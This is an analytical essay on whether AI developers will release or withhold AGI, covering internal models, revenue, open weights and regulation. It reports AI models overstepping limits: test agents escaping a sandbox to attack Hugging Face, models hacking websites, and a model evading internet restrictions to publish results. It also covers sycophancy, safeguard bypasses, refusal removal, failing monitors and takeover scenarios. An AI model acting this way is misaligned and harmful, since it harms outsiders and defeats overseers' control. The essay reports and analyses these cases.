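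Faster releases don't guarantee that the public is catching up, because faster progress increases the ratio between the lengths of tasks the internal and public models can do. Suppose the doubling time for task length falls from four months to two, and the company cuts its lead from three months to two. The public waits less, but the internal model can now do tasks twice as long as the public model can, up from 1.7 times as long.

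Outsiders can't use these calculations to check a large lead, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models of 2026 had already reached that level. A model that handles tasks twice as long also isn't necessarily twice as useful, and a firm that needs only short answers might notice no difference.

The size of a lead also depends on the measure. On Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Zvi estimated was about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%. Zvi guessed that the index understated Model 2 because Anthropic had not bothered to give an internal model a full range of general skills. The research test may exaggerate the difference, since the older Mythos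 Preview scored 54.8%, more than Mythos 5.

### What companies do with unreleased models

Axios reported that Anthropic's staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, multi-step tasks and generating data. That data can help train later models, so the public may benefit from Model 2 without using it, if a model on sale was trained on its output.

The companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so an independent count might differ.

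OpenAI reported a milestone instead of a percentage. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September, it announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. The system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

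None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes. If the 26% of work led by Claude once took 26% of the researchers' time and now takes none, and the other 74% takes as long as before, the whole job would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain would be smaller, since supervising Claude takes time. The figures for code have a similar problem, because writing code is only one part of research, and a program that Claude writes in a minute may still need days of computing to produce a result.

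Even a modest gain in research speed could widen the lead. If progress depended only on research speed, working 1.35 times as fast would cut a doubling time of four months to about three, and a company model three months ahead could then handle tasks twice as long as a public model could. The effect would probably be smaller, because progress also depends on computing power, which researchers can't increase by writing code faster.

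The direct evidence also points to a modest effect. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it judged the model "well below" its human researchers and engineers, and found that the model was speeding up the company's research in line with existing trends. METR's tests supported this assessment. In a July 2026 study, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few for a general conclusion, but the study shows that an agent can complete the engineering and still do poor science.

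There are signs that this could change. Axios reported in August that Anthropic was seeing models improve at automated research at an increasing rate. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Its September judgement concerned a model about to go on sale, which may have been weaker at research than its best internal model. Outsiders therefore have fairly good evidence that the effect was small in the summer of 2026, but they might not notice quickly if it became large.

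### Apollo Research's argument about internal deployment

In a 2025 report, Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and later became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, argued that the most advanced systems would exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that built them. It reasoned that skilled AI researchers are a company's most valuable and scarcest resource, so a model that can do their work lets the company develop better models faster, and those can do still more of the work. Keeping the model internal also hides the company's progress from competitors and avoids outside scrutiny.

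Apollo saw two main dangers. A model whose goals differed from its makers' could influence how its successors were developed, and the company might lose control of them. A company could also gain a great deal of power without outsiders noticing. Apollo found almost no rules aimed at internal deployment and warned that there was little time to make them. Kokotajlo reached a similar view and wants companies to promise not to build AGI in secret.

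Companies almost always use models internally before releasing them, so the important part of Apollo's prediction is that some may never be released. For example, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which was stronger than anything it sold at the time and which its staff used heavily. But the company continued to release other strong models, including Fable 5.1 within three weeks of the risk report.

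Apollo's argument becomes stronger as models do more of the research. While models are much less capable than human researchers, a company gains little by keeping its best one to itself, and it can sell the model while also using it internally. If a model could replace most of the research staff, the advantage over rivals from keeping it private might be worth more than the revenue from selling it. The evidence from 2026 predates that point, so it can't show what a company would do after reaching it.

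The public now knows more about internal models than it did when Apollo wrote. Zvi, who had been sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, came to value them because the company disclosed a lot in them that it did not have to. Anthropic could stop doing so, though laws could require some of this disclosure.

### When an unreleased model affects the public

A model can affect the public even if the public doesn't use it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. OpenAI told Axios that Astra was not involved.

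Restrictions on customers could not have prevented this, because no customer was using the agents. OpenAI has since recognised that unauthorised actions by a model are a risk in internal development as well as after release. Before the attack, it mainly monitored internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not monitor some other work in which models used tools. The system it described in August covers more of this work and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert is about a possible serious breach and staff can't rule it out within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the model.

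Anthropic found a similar problem in its own tests. According to Zvi, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. A company may therefore not know at the time that an internal model has affected outsiders.

In one less harmful case, people outside OpenAI benefited from an idea by a model they couldn't use, but only because the model disobeyed its instructions. OpenAI asked its long-horizon model to improve the training of a small language model, a task on which programmers compete in public, and told it to report the results only in an internal chat. Instead, the model got round the restrictions on its internet access and posted the results to the competition's public page. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but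 other competitors had already read it, and several later records built on the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

Unreleased models can also change how people work when nothing has gone wrong. The mathematician Terence Tao warned, in a comment that Willison quoted on 9 September, that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas. A company with a strong internal model has an advantage in such a contest, because the mathematician who started the work may have only a weaker public one.

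## Commercial reasons to release or withhold AGI

A company with an AGI could sell access to it or keep it for its own research, investments and products. In 2026 the leading AI companies had strong commercial reasons to sell their best models, because they had to pay for enormous amounts of computing power and their rivals were selling similar models. These reasons would be weaker for a company that was far ahead of its rivals, or that gained more from an hour of the model's work than customers would pay for it. Even such a company probably couldn't keep AGI to itself for long if other developers kept publishing the weights of models nearly as good.

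### Revenue and computing costs

The table shows how much OpenAI and Anthropic earned and lost in the third quarter of 2026.

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Where the figures come from | Unnamed people, describing what OpenAI told investors | Unaudited accounts in a public filing |

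Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish them before listing its shares on Nasdaq, although Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted that the quarter's accounts were unaudited. OpenAI is still private. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) took the revenue figure from one unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) took the size of the loss from The Information, which also relied on an unnamed source.

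The two revenue figures are not directly comparable. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), when customers buy models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full amount they pay, while OpenAI counts only its own share on some of these sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100, but OpenAI might record $80.

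Estimates of OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) have varied even more. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that the figure had fallen from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* that annualised revenue had not grown in two months and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

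Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. It cost $10 billion in the third quarter, or 59% of revenue, and much of the future cost is fixed. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses their computers, and can leave those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaks them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) noted that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

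By the time it listed, Anthropic had committed to spending about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reported that $70.7 billion of this was due within 12 months of the end of September. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion a year, so it needs to grow just to pay these bills out of revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimated that its annual revenue must eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

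This makes it very hard for Anthropic to withhold its best models permanently, but it could afford to withhold them for a while. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised about $105 billion more by selling shares in November. Together, these would cover its computing commitments for the coming year more than three times over. OpenAI is less able to afford a delay, since it spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns and depends on investors for the difference.

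Advertising revenue also gives companies a reason to serve people who don't pay. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies that more than a billion people use it for free. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Advertising probably wouldn't cover the cost of running an expensive model for those users, so they would be more likely to get a small version of an AGI.

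### Investors and rivals

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion. The offer price was $83, and the shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. That is roughly 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors are paying mainly for future growth. If Anthropic withheld a much better model without explanation, investors would probably expect less growth and the shares would fall.

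A lower share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to keep staff who own shares, but ordinary shareholders could not force a release. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated public purpose.

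On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe before training or deploying them. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that the company had delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, even as demand for Claude grew. But a delay before the listing is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if waiting cost its shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow the development of the most advanced models unless the rest of the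 industry did too.

Competition also pushes companies to release AGI. If two of them reach AGI in the same month and only one sells it, the other loses customers and the public gets AGI anyway. Rivals can also force prices down. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts had reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's listing and advertised it as better than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on one test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

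A company with a large lead is under much less pressure to release a new model. It can keep selling its older model, which is still the best on the market, and use the new one itself. The 2026 releases all took place in a close race, so a company far ahead of everyone else would probably be slower to release an AGI than those companies were to release their models.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI also argues that releasing models makes them safer. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases a series of gradually stronger models and uses what happens with each to improve the next. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and make rules. He added that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and risks changed, for example because releases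 helped malicious people or accelerated an unsafe race.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains the assumption behind the policy. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, in which case it would have made sense to practice by treating weak models with more caution than they needed. It now expects continuous improvement. If each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, finding mistakes in one helps prepare for the next.

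Public use appears to reveal problems that testing misses. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulsive plans. The company's tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it, and later added a check for this kind of flattery to its pre-release tests. Fable 5 may be another example, since Amazon researchers got round its safeguards within three days of launch despite extensive testing beforehand.

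These cases show that a company can learn from releasing a model, but not that release is always the best way to learn. The GPT-4o update reached millions of people before OpenAI withdrew it. Companies discovered some of the most worrying behaviour of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, in models that the public couldn't use. Public use is most informative about misuse and effects on large numbers of people, but a company can learn a good deal about how a model acts on its own by using it internally.

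Iterative deployment also works only if the first serious mistake is small enough to correct. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot, but it could not undo the release of a disease that someone had designed with a model's help. The policy suits OpenAI's business, so the company has a reason to overestimate the benefits. No company has been able to compare what happened after it released its models with what would have happened otherwise.

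### Reasons to keep a model internal

A company that is short of computing power has a reason to withhold a model even if the model is harmless. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models had consistently exceeded the computing power available. Its researchers can't use the chips that serve customers. To get more chips quickly, it has to rent them on short contracts at much higher prices. It rented $5 billion worth in the third quarter, which was a main cause of its operating loss.

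The model may also be worth more to the company's own research than to customers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to "close the loop" by using AI to improve AI, and as a claim that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. Under this plan, selling Claude is partly a way to pay for the research. Anthropic also warned investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold in its safety policy for AI that has dramatically accelerated progress.

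An AGI could also make money for its developer without customers, by trading on financial markets. In 2019, when OpenAI had almost no revenue, Altman said the company would one day ask a generally intelligent system how to earn a return for its investors. Trading would probably need far fewer chips than serving the public, so it would not compete with customers for computing power. But the developer would have to keep the model secret to keep its advantage, because prices would adjust once other traders had the same model. Returns would also shrink as the developer traded larger sums, since its own purchases would push prices up.

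Distillation also makes selling access to a model less valuable. A competitor sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own cheaper model to produce similar ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such customers pay for what they use, so distillation increases revenue at first. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) noted that this raised doubts about whether demand for Anthropic's products would last, and that Anthropic did not disclose in its amended filing how much revenue came from distillation.

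Companies can limit distillation by closing suspicious accounts and by hiding the model's reasoning, so that competitors see only the final answer. Neither method stops it completely. A company that thinks a year's lead is worth more than a year's sales might therefore withhold the model or sell access only to vetted customers.

Legal liability could also discourage release, because customers could do more damage with a more capable model, and the victims might sue the developer. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that a coalition of advocacy groups was suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they had knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The suit concerns building such models as well as selling them, so keeping a model private would not necessarily protect a company from this kind of claim. Internal models can also harm outsiders,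 as the July attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. They planned to build a safe superintelligence without selling any other product first, which SSI argued would protect its work from short-term commercial demands.

SSI has no customers, so it depends on investors who are willing to wait. It had raised about $3 billion by November 2025, when Sutskever discussed the plan on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He argued that the company was less far behind in research than in funding, because larger companies spend much of their computing power on customers. Anthropic's accounts only partly support this. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving customers took up no more than 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026. At least $5.9 billion went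 on training, research and internal use, nearly twice what SSI had raised in its first year and a half.

Sutskever also qualified the plan in that interview. He still liked being free of day-to-day competition, but he said SSI might release something earlier because superintelligence might take a long time to build. He had also come to think it important for people to see powerful AI in use, because they find it hard to imagine what such a system can do from reading about it. He said SSI would release the system gradually even if it went straight to superintelligence.

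Sutskever is now closer to OpenAI's position. He no longer describes a long period of secrecy followed by a sudden release, though he and OpenAI still disagree about how capable the first product should be. But SSI has not yet had to choose whether to release or withhold AGI, and its investors will eventually want a return.

### A simple model of the choice

A simple model of how a company divides its chips shows the effect of these reasons. Suppose the company has a fixed number of chips and can use each hour of a chip's time, or chip-hour, to serve customers or do its own research. Let *P* be what it earns by selling the chip-hour. Let *S* be the sale's strategic gains, such as market share, lessons from public use and investors' confidence, minus losses from distillation or lawsuits. Let *V* be what the chip-hour is worth to the company's research. The company sells the chip-hour if *P*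 + *S* is greater than *V* and withholds it if *V* is greater.

In an example with invented prices, selling a chip-hour earns a company $10 and brings a strategic gain worth $2. The company sells when internal use is worth less than the $12 total, for example $8, and withholds when it is worth more, for example $15.

In practice, the company will serve the customers who pay most and run its researchers' best experiments first, so each further hour it sells or uses internally is worth less than the one before. Suppose the first hour sold is worth $20, including the strategic gain, and the value falls steadily to $10 if the company sells all its time. Suppose the value of internal use also falls by $10 between the first hour and the last. The company does best if it divides its time so that the last hour sold is worth the same as the last hour used internally.

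| Value of the first internal hour | Share of chips kept for research | Share sold to customers | Value of the last hour in each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 100% | $10 |
| $16 | 30% | 70% | $13 |
| $20 | 50% | 50% | $15 |
| $24 | 70% | 30% | $17 |
| $30 | 100% | 0% | $20 |

Once the first hour of internal use is worth at least $30, the company sells no access, because even its least useful research is worth at least as much as its best sale. Below $30, it sells some access. As the model gets better at research, customers would therefore probably see tighter limits and higher prices before they lost access completely.

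Distillation can lead a company to withhold a model it would otherwise sell, even if the model's abilities stay the same. Suppose each hour sold helps competitors enough to cost the company $10. The first hour sold is then worth $10 instead of $20. A company that values its first internal hour at $24 would have sold 30% of its chip time without distillation, but with it the company would sell none, because even its last internal hour is worth $14.

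A competitor's release could encourage a company to release AGI or to withhold it. It lowers the price the company can charge, which makes selling less attractive. But it also makes secrecy less valuable, and the company may permanently lose customers if it has nothing comparable to offer. In the close race of 2026, the reasons to release seem to have been stronger.

Anthropic's accounts resemble the middle of the table. Tom's Hardware estimated that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers, who paid it $16.3 billion. It spent at least two and a half times as much on training, research and internal use as on serving customers, even though it had more demand than it could serve. This suggests that Anthropic already values internal use very highly. But customers pay for Claude because earlier research made it good, so some of that spending is needed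 to stay in business. The figures are also averages, and the next customer might have paid much less.

The model leaves out the option of getting more chips. If the company could quickly rent as many as it wanted for $4 an hour, it could make a sale worth $12 and also do research worth $15. It has to choose between them only while chips are scarce. A company could also set a very high price instead of withholding AGI. If internal use were worth $30 an hour, it could sell to anyone who paid more than that. The AGI would then technically be available to the public, but few people could afford it.

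### Selling a small model and keeping the large one

A company may withhold its largest model and still sell a smaller one, because the smaller one can earn more per chip-hour. Suppose a job takes ten chip-hours on the large model and one on the small model, and customers will pay $60 for the large model's work and $20 for the small model's. The large model then earns $6 per chip-hour, while the small one earns $20.

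If a chip-hour of research is worth $12, the company should sell the small model and keep the large one. It would sell both if research were worth less than $6, and neither if it were worth more than $20. If engineers made the large model efficient enough to do the job in three chip-hours instead of ten, it would earn $20 per chip-hour, more than the $12 from research, and the company would sell it too.

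The company can also make money from the large model indirectly by using it to produce training data for the small one, and competitors can't distil the large model directly. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra. In October OpenAI also added GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for high-volume work such as processing invoices.

OpenAI still sold Astra, so this has not yet led it to withhold its largest GPT-6 model. But a company with an AGI could release a small model good enough for most office work and keep the one that could do original research to itself. People might reasonably disagree about whether the public then had AGI.

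### How open-weight models limit secrecy

A company's decision to withhold an AGI matters less if someone else publishes the weights of a similar model. Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by comparing the dates when the best model of each kind first reached a given level. Its *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. Its *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025) used a broader index of capabilities and found an average lag of about three months since 2023.

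Epoch later estimated that Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open ones, trailed the best American models by about seven months on average. All these measurements predate GPT-6. They may also understate the delay, because a developer can train a model to do well on known benchmarks without making it equally good at other work.

If the same pattern held for AGI, a company could not keep it to itself for long. The dated cases from 2026 suggest that companies had new abilities at least one to three months before the public. If open-weight models followed three to seven months after public release, anyone could download a comparable model roughly four to ten months after the company first had one. The public would then have AGI, though the company might have something much stronger by that time.

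Withholding the AGI could lengthen the delay before open-weight developers catch up. These developers learn from public models, both by distilling them and by seeing what is possible. If the leading company sold and published nothing, open-weight developers would have to make the remaining discoveries on their own. The estimate of four to ten months assumes that the best models will still be sold, so it is probably too short for an AGI that a company kept secret.

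The cost of running the model could also limit access. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte of memory, which requires at least 13 specialist chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people don't own that much hardware, but hosting companies can run the model and charge for its use. If the AGI needed thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each difficult task, though, most people could not afford to use it even though they could download it.

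Developers may also stop publishing their best models. In early 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would build AGI and make it open source. According to AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), representatives of the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a similar intention in early 2025. But in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. Promises to open-source AGI are easy to make while AGI is distant. A company that had spent tens of billions of dollars on an AGI would have a strong reason to sell it rather than give it away, and a government might forbid it to publish the weights.

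### The dispute over open release

Zuckerberg made one of the best-known cases for open weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). With open weights, people can adapt a model to their needs, keep their data private, and avoid depending on one company. He argued that wide access would stop a few companies from gaining too much power, and that governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to defend against criminals who had the same models. He also acknowledged that Meta had a commercial reason, since it did not make its money by selling access to models. Giving them away therefore cost it less than it would cost OpenAI.

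The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 strengthened the point about dependence, because no one could have cut off people running an open-weight model on their own machines. Outside researchers can also examine open weights directly, so they have a better chance of finding hidden faults.

The AI Frontiers article, a guest commentary, argues that releasing an AGI's weights would be one of the most irresponsible acts in history. It points out that users can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, which cost about $200 in server fees for Llama 2, an earlier Meta model. An AGI without refusals could give a terrorist the help of an expert in weapons or computer viruses. The article adds that the US and its allies already have such experts, so they would gain less than their enemies.

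The evidence that refusals can be removed is strong, so a developer can't rely on them to make an open AGI safe. The claim about who would gain is less convincing. Rich countries have plenty of experts, but most hospitals, small businesses and volunteer software projects don't, and they could use an AGI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The balance probably depends on the field. As with staged release, defenders would benefit more in computer security than in biology.

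The article also argues that people would lose control of an openly released AGI. It predicts that copies would earn money, rent servers, improve themselves and spread like an invasive species until they replaced humans as the dominant beings on Earth. It calls this outcome virtually inevitable, but that depends on several uncertain steps. Some copies would have to pursue their own goals, get enough computing power, and avoid or defeat the people and other AI systems trying to stop them. High running costs would make this harder at first, though they would probably fall.

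The argument that release is irreversible doesn't depend on that prediction. A company can publish weights later but can't recall them, so it has a good reason to wait while the risks are unclear, even if it thinks open release would probably turn out well. The argument is less persuasive if another developer is about to publish a similar model, because the danger would then exist anyway and the company would only lose its influence over how the first open AGI was built.

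## What governments and shared safety limits could block

Even if a company builds an AGI and wants to sell it, others might be able to stop it. In June 2026, a US government order kept Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, off the market for 18 days. European regulators can remove a model from their market. The main US state laws require companies to disclose risks but don't let officials forbid a release. Existing rules barely limit what a company does with a model internally. In November, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's leaders each proposed limits that could also stop a company from building a model. Neither proposal was binding by early December.

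### What the US government can already do

The June order relied on export controls, which limit who may receive sensitive technology. These rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted some of the company's internal use as well as its sales. As Anthropic described it, the order did not bar American staff from using the models.

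The government could use the same power to keep an AGI from the public while still letting the developer and approved organisations use it. Access was split this way briefly in June, when selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 several days before the public regained access to Fable 5.

Officials can also influence a release without issuing an order. The administration was involved in OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 in June, and OpenAI objected to that arrangement becoming the default. Astra later went through a voluntary White House review. Such a review has no legal force, but a company that had seen the government shut down Fable 5 would have good reason to cooperate.

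### What existing laws cover

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the clearest legal power over release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

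The Act mainly covers models that a company offers in the EU. Its rules for general-purpose models are not meant to apply to purely internal work, as long as that work isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company could therefore avoid most of these rules by keeping an AGI for its own research or selling it only outside the EU.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but doesn't let the state block a release. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so officials may learn something about a model the public can't use. The state can fine developers that break these rules. New York's RAISE Act, which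 takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. The accord is voluntary, and Qubit's *Az OpenAI közös felső határt szabna a mesterséges intelligencia fejlettségének* (2026) points out that it does not require the companies to do anything. Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

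The prospects for a binding federal law have improved slightly since October. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections and take control in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that their leaders support legislation but that the White House may not welcome it. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A new federal law is possible in 2027, but it would probably need either Trump's agreement or many Republican votes.

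### Amodei's plan to slow development

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should make models more capable at a slower rate. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that in the attack on Hugging Face, a large group of agents had pursued a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

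He did not propose a halt. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn more from current models, and he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that the second step raises legal problems. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies might need the government's permission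 to slow down together.

Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. This would be the worst version of the plan for anyone who wants public access, because customers would have to wait while the companies advanced as fast as before.

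The sequel, published on 30 November, partly addresses this problem because its rules would apply inside companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for a US law:

- Companies would assess the risks of a powerful model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and unsafe ones could be blocked.
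- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A new frontier model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability until their safeguards had improved to match.

The waiting period restricts research but not sales. Suppose a company finishes training an AGI on 1 March and the law requires it to wait 90 days. The company could not use the AGI to develop a successor until 30 May, but it could sell access in April if the model passed its tests. Customers could use the model before the company's researchers could use it for their most valuable work. The law would presumably have to restrict customers' use too. Otherwise, a rival could buy access and do the same research during the wait.

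A wait of 60 to 90 days is long by the standards of 2026, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. In Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares the wait to a nuclear reactor's control rod, which slows the reaction. The wait would slow progress most if models were doing much of the research, because people still doing most of it themselves could carry on with the older models and lose less time.

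Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of these rules. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it plans to try a 14-day wait and has delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model from November to January. It wants to use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

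The delay is evidence that Anthropic will accept some competitive disadvantage, because rivals can keep training in the meantime. But Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence while encouraging others to copy safety practices that are far from good enough. Before listing its shares, Anthropic told investors that Amodei's call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

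### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

OpenAI's leaders want to limit how capable models become, whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly they improve. In a September essay, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued for shared thresholds, outside audits and voluntary pauses when developers can't show that the risks are under control. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, suggested a way to measure the thresholds. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores since GPT-3.5, a kind of result that companies normally keep secret.

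Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to cross an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that one such milestone could be a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. After the first limit, developers would agree on others. Pachocki thought this was urgent because AI could produce many advances in training methods in quick succession as soon as 2027.

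Altman and Brockman took up the idea in a statement on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, with developers having to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI's reason for a limit is that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.

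OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor the model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. One reason, which Brockman explained in Business Today, is that future models may do more of their computation without writing out the reasoning that researchers now read. A company could then have a model that passed every behavioural test without anyone knowing how it reached its decisions.

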